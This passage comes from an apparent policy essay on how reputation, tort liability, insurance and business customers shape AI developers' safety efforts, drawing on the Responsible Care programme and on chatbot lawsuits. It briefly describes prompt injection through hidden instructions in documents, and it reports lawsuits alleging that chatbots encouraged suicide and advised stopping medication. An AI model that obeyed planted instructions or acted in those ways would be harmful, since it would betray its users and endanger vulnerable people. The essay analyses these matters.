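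*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) applies this method to five US companies. Their shares lost 21.04% on average in the short term, while the wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. A company that expected to lose a fifth of its value would have a strong reason to be cautious.

But five companies are far too few to establish such a figure, because one collapse could account for much of the average. The companies with AI incidents also had higher bankruptcy risk and weaker cash flow than those without, so some may already have been in financial trouble. And because they were users of AI, their losses are weak evidence of how investors treat its developers. Researchers have studied share prices after cyberattacks much more extensively, and their estimates range from average losses of hundreds of millions of dollars to no reliable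 average effect.

A similar study of frontier developers would be difficult. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in 2025. Google and Meta are publicly traded, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so a chatbot's failure may barely move their share prices. Private investors can offer less in the next funding round, but so much else changes between rounds that an outsider could rarely trace a lower price to one incident.

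### Research that helps a company's image

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by approach and considered whether each approach would help a company improve its reputation, comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

The largest group, with 31 papers, was about improving human feedback, which means training models on people's judgements of their answers. Delaney and colleagues noted that this training is reasonably good at stopping chatbots from offending users, so it prevents embarrassing incidents. They found no papers on controlling a model that might not act as its developer intends or on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, and one on building small examples of deceptive models to study them.

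Companies did the most work on the failures their customers were most likely to see, which is roughly what a concern for reputation would produce. But training on human feedback also makes a chatbot more helpful, so a company with no interest in its reputation might have done the same research to improve sales. The second-largest group, 19 papers on mechanistic interpretability, is harder to explain by reputation, because ordinary users would never notice this attempt to work out what is happening inside a model.

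Published papers are also an incomplete record of the companies' research. Delaney and colleagues pointed out that companies can safely publish most interpretability research, but publishing some work on resisting attacks could help attackers. Their analysis left out the values of founders and employees, although all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Those values could explain some of the research that brings little commercial benefit.

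The prediction that companies with more reputation at stake do more on safety is only partly right. Anthropic, which has made caution part of its brand, and OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, came first and second in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety grades. But Meta is one of the best-known companies in the world and received a D. Perhaps a company has to be known for safety in particular before it has much to lose from carelessness. Anthropic's founders, though, may have held their beliefs about safety before the company had a reputation to protect, which would make the correlation poor evidence that reputation drives safety efforts.

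### When a whole industry shares one reputation

In many industries, outsiders cannot tell the careful companies from the careless ones, so an accident at one damages the reputation of all of them. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) compares this shared reputation to a commons, such as a fishery, that any user can spoil. It cites research on drug recalls in which one company's recall reduced the value of a group of 50 rivals' shares by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company at fault.

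In the 1980s, accidents at individual companies damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and other accidents were also well publicised. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Except for people living within a few miles of a plant, the public made little distinction between chemical companies.

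The industry's main US trade association responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Under the codes, companies had to keep reducing waste and releases, but each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report, and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

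Frontier safety frameworks are similar, in that developers write their own thresholds and largely decide for themselves whether they have met them.

### Did Responsible Care reduce pollution?

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that US factories must report to the federal government. Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so they weighted each one by its toxicity:

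*E* = Σ *w* × *e*

Here *e* is the number of pounds of a chemical that a factory releases, *w* is the weight for that chemical and *E* is the factory's weighted total across 246 chemicals. The weight is the inverse of the amount whose accidental release requires emergency action. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. King and Lenox then estimated how much each factory would normally release given its size and type, and measured how far its actual figure was above or below that estimate.

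Larger, better-known companies that depended more on chemicals had the most to lose from the industry's bad name, and they joined more often, as the theory predicts. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business also joined more often. King and Lenox suggest that these poor performers gained the most from the protection of a respectable label, because outsiders find it harder to pick out the bad companies when every company signs the same principles. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen".

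Once in the programme, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant in the simpler analyses, but not when King and Lenox used fixed effects, which compare each company only with itself over time. That test had little relevant data, because most members had joined at the start and few companies changed status later. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had not made members improve faster, but did not claim that it had slowed them down.

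The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Concern for their reputation may therefore have made chemical companies cleaner, even though Responsible Care, the programme designed to protect that reputation, did not. King and Lenox raise the possibility that the programme improved non-members' performance more than members', by turning the attention of campaigners and others towards companies outside it.

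In the same article, the industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Later research on the original version found worse results than King and Lenox had. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 factories between 1988 and 2001 and adjusted statistically for the kinds of company that joined. They found that membership raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable factories outside the programme. The programme may have done better at preventing accidents, since some estimates for the same years suggest that members had fewer.

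From 2005, members had to be certified by an independent third party, which should have made it harder to join in name only. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 factories before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. These results do not rule out small improvements, but they suggest that outside audits alone may not fix a weak voluntary programme.

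### A better reputation without better conduct

Barnett and King measured how Responsible Care affected the chemical industry's standing with investors. They used an event study to estimate how chemical accidents affected the share prices of companies that were not at fault. Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The drop grew to about 1.1% after Bhopal and became negligible after Responsible Care began.

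The improvement came about because accidents at member companies did less harm to the rest of the industry than before. Members' own shares were no better protected than other companies' shares, so a company could benefit without joining the programme, a problem Lenox calls free riding.

Barnett and King think openness probably calmed investors and neighbours. They quote a city manager who toured an Exxon plant, learned about its safety precautions and lost many of his fears. If members really were having fewer accidents, some of that calm was justified. On pollution, however, the programme seems to have improved the industry's reputation without improving its members' conduct. A trade association can protect a shared reputation by changing what people think, which would not restore a fishery.

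The share-price evidence also has limits. Barnett and King's models explain only 1% to 2% of the variation in returns, and other things changed between the periods they compared. Nor did they claim that losses of this size had driven companies to create the programme; they thought fear of another major disaster mattered more.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the US nuclear industry's self-regulation, which Joseph Rees judged highly successful after studying it closely. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and a federal regulator was ready to act against those that ignored the industry's own inspectors. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete intensely and no US regulator has comparable powers over them. King later argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective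 programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. If he is right, a shared reputation is a poor substitute for the threat of regulation, because it works best alongside that threat.

Anthropic described the same shared risk for AI in its registration statement. According to Boston 25 News, the company warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models cause no harm. A shared reputation reduces a developer's reward for caution, since it can do everything right and still suffer for a rival's mistake. It also gives the developer a reason to want its rivals to be careful. The developer can share safety research or press rivals to adopt common standards, but it cannot make them comply, so a company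 worried about its reputation may want the government to regulate its competitors.

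## Lawsuits, liability and insurance

A careful AI company can lose public trust over a rival's mistake, but it rarely has to pay damages for it, because the person suing must show which company caused the injury. Liability can therefore reward caution more precisely than reputation does, although lawsuits also bring bad publicity, which makes the effects of liability and reputation hard to separate.

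### What an injured person has to prove

In the United States, most claims over harm from AI fall under tort law, the largely judge-made rules that let people sue over injuries. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), tort law already applies to frontier developers because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to hurt other people or damage their property. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the company failed to take such care and that this failure caused a foreseeable injury.

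People hurt by a defective product can sue under product liability, usually by arguing that its design was unsafe or that the maker failed to warn them. Some of the rules resemble negligence, and others are closer to strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The mix varies by state. Van der Merwe and colleagues found few rulings on whether software counts as a product. In 2024, the usual answer seemed to be no, unless the software was part of a physical object.

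### What a precaution is worth

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand set out a simple test of reasonable care. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Let *B* be the cost of the precaution, *L* the size of the harm, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ the chance of the harm without and with the precaution. The company should act if:

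*B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

Suppose a $60,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $10 million harm from 2% to 1%. Expected damages fall from $200,000 to $100,000, so the precaution saves more than it costs.

The company's own costs depend on the legal rule. The next table assumes that victims always sue and that they win whenever the law entitles them to.

| Rule | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it |
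|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $200,000 | $160,000 |
| Negligence | $200,000 | $60,000 |

A company that wants to save money takes reasonable precautions under both strict liability and negligence. Having taken them, it owes nothing under negligence, but under strict liability it still pays for any harm its precautions don't prevent.

Suppose victims can prove their case only half the time. Under strict liability, the company skips the precaution, because skipping it costs $100,000 and taking it costs $110,000. Under negligence, taking it is still cheaper, but only if victims can prove their case more than 30% of the time.

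That rate could be lower for many victims of AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a model to steal a bank customer's login details. The customer may never learn that AI was involved or whose model it was. Election interference is even harder to bring to court, because it seldom causes the physical injury or property damage that tort law handles well.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

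Courts rarely have figures as clear as these, so they also look at what other companies do. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If most frontier developers test their models for a certain danger before release, a company that skips the test may have trouble defending that decision to a jury.

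A company can follow its industry's standard practice and still be held liable, so companies cannot protect themselves simply by agreeing on a low standard. In a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for lost cargo because their boats had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few owners supplied radios at the time.

Plaintiffs can also use a company's own publications against it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a 2026 suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, who died after ChatGPT allegedly planned her withdrawal from epilepsy medicine. Their lawyers point out that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for its models, makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule but lets users override its guidance on medical advice. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how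 to build the protection Wan needed. OpenAI called her death heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued.

A company's warnings about its product can also weaken its defence in court. A company can often escape liability for a criminal's use of its product if it could not have foreseen that use. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this defence will be harder for frontier developers, since many of them acknowledge that people could seriously misuse their models. For example, a developer that lists biological weapons as a danger in its safety framework has publicly admitted that the danger is foreseeable.

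Publishing a standard thus gives a developer a reason to meet it and a reason to promise less in the next one. Several companies have weakened their pledges to pause development, perhaps for the second reason, but competition explains the change at least as well.

### Harms too large to pay for

Tort law works through money, so its influence ends where a company's money ends. If *A* is the most a company can lose, a precaution is worth this much to it:

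(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × the smaller of *L* and *A*

A precaution that lowers the chance of a $1 trillion harm by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion to society, but only $100 million to a company that can lose at most $100 billion. If the precaution costs $300 million, the company will turn it down, although society would have gained $700 million. This is called the judgment-proof problem, and it remains however skilled the victims' lawyers are.

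Growth may not remove it either. The stock market valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion when its shares began trading, which is more than the harm in the example. But much of that value depends on future profits, and a catastrophe could destroy those long before a court ruled. Shareholders would then lose nearly everything with or without a lawsuit, so the prospect of damages would give them little extra reason for caution. Judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they consider such liability unfair, as van der Merwe and colleagues note.

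A company motivated by liability will therefore probably work hardest to prevent harms of moderate size with a known victim and a cause that lawyers can prove. It will probably also change its products after lawsuits and after rulings that make damages more likely, and it may avoid creating records that a plaintiff could use. The federal retreat from regulation should make little difference to its behavior. The best evidence comes from two cases about teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots.

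### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, became deeply attached to one of these chatbots before his death in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She claimed that the company lacked proper safety measures and did not respond adequately when her son wrote about harming himself (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Garcia also sued the company's founders and Google, which had made a $2.7 billion licensing deal with the company in 2024 and hired the founders (Gulf News, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*).

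In December 2024, after Garcia's lawsuit and another one, Character.AI announced safety features for teenagers, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let Garcia's claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead.

Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned particular features of its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the judge left open whether it was a product. They may disagree because the ruling decided only whether the claims were strong enough to continue. The judge was also not prepared to hold that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's words.

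In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026, before any court had ruled on the merits, the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with the families in four other cases on undisclosed terms. Van der Merwe and colleagues had pointed out that most tort claims settle, which leaves other companies with few rulings to learn from.

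Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reported that the company listed assets and liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million. The lawsuits were part of its trouble, but it was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month on computing and staff. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reported that the January settlements had still not been finalized or paid.

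Character.AI's staff and technology may come through the bankruptcy better than its creditors. Disney hired most of the employees and offered $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the technology. The Russian article *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026) reports that, under the draft court order, the lawsuits would stay with the bankrupt company. On 2 December, Character.AI announced that a new company called Smirks and Pangs would buy the app and the business for $24.7 million in cash. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that a judge still had to approve both sales, with a hearing due the following Monday.

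According to court documents described in the Russian article, lawsuits and regulatory risk had put off earlier buyers and investors, so liability clearly hurt the company. But Character.AI also reached the limit of what it could pay even though there had been no catastrophe. If its former staff can carry on elsewhere while families wait with other creditors to be paid, other small companies may learn from the case to worry less about being sued. Google can afford to pay damages, and because it is also a defendant, large companies have a reason to check the safety of start-ups whose technology and staff they want.

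### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. Their complaint says ChatGPT was defectively designed, lacked proper warnings and encouraged Adam's suicide. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own systems. They had flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16.

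OpenAI denied responsibility. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It has also called ChatGPT a service in its filings, and the product liability claims could fail if a court agrees.

In February 2026, a California court brought the Raines' case together with 11 others, and one judge in San Francisco now handles the early stages of all 12. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) dates the request to 14 November 2025 and the hearing to 30 January 2026. The order did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

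Five of the eight cases in the original request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four rely on negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a law meant to prevent a certain harm counts as negligence. Deliberately encouraging a suicide is a crime in California, and the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT did this. A criminal law that predates chatbots could therefore help set the standard of care for them.

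The families were still fighting OpenAI in court when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) on 1 December 2026. By then OpenAI faced many more claims, including coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general had filed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the states' suits to claims over teenagers' use of social media that Meta had settled in August.

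Other plaintiffs say ChatGPT helped users hurt someone else. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University sued over the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Survivors of a school shooting in Canada filed 30 new suits in a single day (Field, 2026, *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting*). After a man in Connecticut killed his mother and himself, their estates sued OpenAI separately. In April 2026 a federal judge let the son's case continue alongside the mother's (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

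These cases also matter for larger risks. If courts make a developer pay because its model helped a gunman, lawyers could use similar reasoning when a model helps someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. But liability will give developers much less reason to prevent misuse if courts decide that the gunman alone is responsible.

### The defences that companies still have

For decades, internet companies have relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects them from liability for what other people post. Plaintiffs now try to avoid it by suing over a product's design instead of its content. This worked in a California trial about social media addiction, where a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge upheld the verdict on 9 June 2026 and found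 substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the user regardless of content. Meta said it expected to win on appeal.

The argument about design does not always succeed. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed claims that a gambling company had designed its product to be addictive, because the state's product liability law required a physical injury. A rule like that would push companies to focus on preventing deaths and injuries rather than subtler harms such as dependence.

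AI companies in California cannot avoid liability by claiming that their chatbot caused the harm autonomously, under a state law cited in CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026).

### Did the lawsuits produce the safeguards?

Both companies added protections for minors after the suits, but government pressure increased at about the same time. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that covered Character.AI and OpenAI. California enacted a law on such chatbots the next month.

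| Month | Suits and rulings | Government action | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | | |
| December 2024 | | | Character.AI announces features for teenagers |
| May 2025 | Judge lets Garcia's main claims proceed | | |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | | |
| September 2025 | | Federal Trade Commission opens its inquiry | OpenAI launches parental controls |
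| October 2025 | | California enacts its chatbot law | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for minors |

Character.AI's December 2024 safety features are the best evidence that lawsuits matter, because they came within two months of Garcia's suit and well before the federal inquiry or the California law. By the autumn of 2025, lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity were all putting pressure on AI companies, so nobody outside the companies can say which mattered most. For example, Character.AI's strongest measure came five months after the May ruling but in the same month as the California law.

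Lawsuits under existing law can also create a threat of regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) says the lawsuits prompted California politicians to pass bills on chatbot safety. A company that responds to a lawsuit may therefore be more concerned about new legislation than about the jury's verdict.

The safeguards were narrow. They protect young users from a kind of harm that had already led to lawsuits, in which the victims' parents had the chat logs. A company worried about liability would spend its money there. The safeguards may also have gaps. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), Habib's parents allege that in March 2026, 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them. No court has yet tested their account.

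Liability is a much weaker explanation for frontier safety frameworks, which mainly concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Many businesses could sue after a serious cyberattack. But liability gives developers little reason to prevent the worst of these outcomes, so developers who test for them probably have other motives.

### Records that could end up in court

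Before a trial, each side can demand the other's internal documents through a process called discovery. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) warns that discovery can expose design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments, even in cases the company eventually wins. A developer that measures how often its chatbot mishandles suicidal users may be gathering evidence against itself. In their complaint, the Raines cite OpenAI's flags as evidence that the company could have noticed Adam's distress.

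Failing to test also carries legal risk. Testing for known dangers is part of reasonable care, so a company with no test results may look worse to a jury than one with bad results that it acted on. The risk is greatest for a company that finds a fault and does nothing, and that company might have been better off legally if it had not tested.

The evidence on this prediction is mixed. Wan and colleagues linked developers' secrecy about training data partly to copyright lawsuits, which suggests that fear of litigation can lead companies to disclose less. But OpenAI has announced that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, even though this makes it harder to call medical use unforeseeable. The most worrying version of the problem is a company deciding not to run a test, which outsiders would struggle to detect because it would leave little trace.

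### When insurers make companies safer

When an insurer covers an AI company's liability, the insurer gains a reason to prevent losses, and it may know more about safety than the company does. This could offset moral hazard, which is the company's weaker incentive to prevent losses that its insurer will cover.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) weighs moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care, against insurers' efforts to prevent harm. An insurer can make customers bear part of each loss, inspect their work, charge careful ones less, or refuse to cover those that ignore its safety rules. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter regulation. Insurance improves safety overall if these efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

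Some insurers have also failed at this, by charging too little for risk to win customers or by encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where companies tend to be overconfident and may be unable to pay. He expects it to help least with small risks and with harm to a product's own buyers, because market pressure already encourages care there. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

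The trillion-dollar example shows why insurance could help. Suppose the precaution cuts the chance of that harm from 0.2% to 0.1%. An insurer covering all of it would need to charge at least $2 billion without the precaution and $1 billion with it. Taking the precaution would save the company $1 billion on its premium, which is as much as the precaution is worth to society.

But the company would not choose to buy this policy. Without insurance, it can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $200 million. Most of the $2 billion premium would pay to protect other people.

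Insurers do not seem eager to cover AI risks. In 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were among the insurers that asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. An exclusion removes moral hazard, because the company bears its own losses. But it also removes the insurer's financial reason to inspect the company, and it doesn't address losses too large for the company to pay.

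Anthropic said in its registration statement that it might be unable to insure itself adequately. According to CBS News, the company warned that the whole insurance industry might lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers' behaviour makes the warning believable, even though lawyers have every reason to include one.

### Proposals to make liability reach catastrophes

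Legal scholars have suggested several ways to close this gap. Most would need new legislation, and until a legislature acts, those proposals are part of the threat of regulation.

One idea is to hold frontier developers strictly liable. Courts already impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but they note that courts rarely add activities to this category and usually do not apply the rule to dangerous objects after a manufacturer has sold them. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove what caused the harm, and the company could not pay more than it had. Strict liability might also discourage useful work, since a developer would pay for all the harm its model caused while receiving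 only part of the benefit.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts use punitive damages for smaller accidents to penalize developers for risking larger ones. Suppose a careless practice creates a 1% chance of a $10 million accident and a 0.001% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 million, but no court could collect $1 trillion after it happened. A large developer could pay $1 billion, so a court could add that amount in punitive damages if the smaller accident happened. At a 1% chance, the developer's expected payment would be $10 million, equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe.

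To calculate the damages, a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and here they are 100 times the compensation. Developers would have a much stronger reason to hide small accidents. And if no smaller accidents came before a catastrophe, the developer would never face the penalty.

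Trout prefers compulsory insurance, required only of the few largest developers and only for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. His ideal insurer would be a specialist, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. Developers would then share the cost of one another's disasters and have a reason to monitor one another. He would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, because the company would still bear the risk.

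Pricing is a weakness of insurance because insurers have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, and a premium based on a bad estimate would reward the wrong precautions. Trout also responds to the worry that compulsory insurance would crowd out direct regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, because a regulator can demand a precaution before anyone gets hurt, regardless of whether the company could afford to pay damages afterwards.

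## What business customers require

Like a regulator, a large customer can demand a precaution before anyone gets hurt, and a developer that refuses may lose the sale. Anthropic has many such sales at stake. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought the company at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 the year before. Two business customers supply about a fifth of its revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), so either could bargain hard for precautions.

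### From the first questionnaire to renewal

Suppose a bank wants to use an AI model to summarise loan applications. Its security staff first send the developer a questionnaire. They ask who can read the bank's data, how the developer encrypts it and whether the developer has ever had a data breach. The bank would ask most of the same questions if it were buying payroll software.

Certifications let a developer answer many of these questions once for all its customers. For a SOC 2 report, an outside accountant examines a service company's controls. The report must cover security, and the company can add privacy, confidentiality, availability and the accuracy of its processing. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI published in 2023, requires certified companies to put people in charge of AI risks, assess those risks regularly and correct the problems they find. But it sets no limit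 on how often a model may invent facts or how much help it may give a criminal.

The contract then fixes how long the developer may keep the bank's data and whether it may train models on it. A hospital also needs the developer to sign a special agreement, because US health privacy law requires one from companies that handle patient records on its behalf. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a page of rules for its most capable models, directs such customers to a list of the set-ups they may use. The health privacy law is much older than the AI policy that the federal government withdrew in 2025, so the withdrawal did not affect this requirement.

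Many contracts also include an indemnity, a promise to pay the other side's costs if a third party sues. AI developers commonly offer one for copyright claims over what a model writes. This gives them a reason to stop the model copying protected text, but it doesn't protect people whom the model helps to injure. An incident-notice clause requires the developer to warn the customer if someone steals the customer's data, but normally not if a model turns out to be good at planning cyberattacks.

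When the contract comes up for renewal, the bank asks whether the model has been worth its price. By then, its staff will have noticed any invented figures in the summaries, as well as the size of the bill. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant describes a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Politics can also affect renewals. Anthropic warned investors that its disputes with the government, including the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk, could hurt its relationships with commercial customers (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)).

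| Requirement | Ordinary information security | The model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Most questions | A few, such as how the developer tests for errors |
| SOC 2 report | Nearly all of it | Very little |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Some | Indirectly, through the way the company manages risk |
| Data terms | All, together with privacy | None |
| Indemnity | Sometimes, for data breaches | Mainly copying of protected text |
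| Incident notice | Nearly all | Very little |
| Renewal | Whether there has been a breach | Accuracy and usefulness, weighed against price |

### What customers will pay for

Many of these requirements are pass or fail. A bank that insists on a SOC 2 report is unlikely to pay extra for an unusually good one, so a developer has a strong reason to reach the required level but little reason to go beyond it. By contrast, a developer can keep winning customers by improving accuracy.

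If business customers drive safety effort, we should expect developers to concentrate on reliability, privacy and resistance to manipulation. Manipulation includes prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. A bank cares about this because a dishonest loan applicant could try it. We should also expect more safety effort from developers that depend on business revenue than from those that depend on advertising or consumer subscriptions. The federal retreat from regulation should make little difference, since the customers and their contracts remain.

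Business customers will probably give little attention to risks to everyone else. A bank, for example, gains almost nothing when the model it uses refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon. It might worry about its reputation if its supplier were involved in a disaster, but that remote possibility is a weak reason to pay more for a safer model.

### Safety research that also improves the product

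Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers, which provide one test and a baseline from before the federal retreat. The table below groups the research areas roughly by how useful the researchers thought each would be to a company's products.

| Likely benefit to the product | Research areas and number of papers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Human feedback 31, robustness 10, honesty 3 | 44 (55%) |
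| Indirect | Interpretability 19, safety evaluations 9 | 28 (35%) |
| Little or none, or a loss | Power-seeking 3, safety by design 2, unlearning 2, model organisms 1 | 8 (10%) |

Research on human feedback, which made up 39% of the papers, teaches a model to do what people ask instead of just continuing their text. A robust model performs well on unfamiliar inputs and under attack, so customers can use it for work where mistakes are expensive. Delaney and colleagues considered robustness key to selling AI more widely, and they expected honesty research to open new markets too, such as medical diagnosis and financial analysis.

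Most of the neglected research areas were ones that customers had little reason to want. Unlearning removes dangerous knowledge from a model, such as details useful for designing biological weapons. Safety by design is the search for new kinds of AI that would be easier to prove safe, which would not improve this year's product. Work to prevent power-seeking, a model's tendency to gather resources or influence its users never meant it to have, could even make the product worse. Businesses want a model that can plan ahead and pursue a goal persistently enough to run a supply chain, but those same tendencies can lead to power-seeking.

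A lack of customer demand could also explain why there was only one paper on model organisms of misalignment, which are small models that researchers build to deceive or misbehave. Fear of lawsuits may be another reason, since Delaney and colleagues note that such research could count against a company in a negligence case.

These figures fit the prediction, though "usefulness" is so broad that almost any result would have fitted it fairly well. Interpretability might one day help engineers design better models, but no customer was asking for it in 2023. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do. Consumers also like more helpful models, so the research on human feedback is not evidence about business customers in particular.

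Multi-agent safety, which concerns what happens when several AI systems interact, fits this pattern less easily. Delaney and colleagues expected it to become commercially valuable as businesses used more AI agents, yet they counted no papers on it. Their search missed some relevant work, including Google DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between agents. The count also ends before agents became a large business, so it cannot show whether research increased as more businesses adopted them.

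### Do developers that sell to businesses do more?

In the study by Wang and colleagues, eleven companies scored zero for published evidence of model-weight security, including IBM, Salesforce and Cohere, which all sell mainly to businesses. The five that scored above zero were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which also sell a great deal to businesses but own some of the most valuable models.

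The zeros are weak evidence that the companies are careless. Wang and colleagues thought the promise to protect weights was a poor fit for signatories that mostly don't develop models, and IBM gives away the weights of many of its own models. Customers also have little reason to ask about weight security. A theft would hurt the developer and anyone the thieves then attacked, but it wouldn't expose the bank's loan files, which are stored elsewhere.

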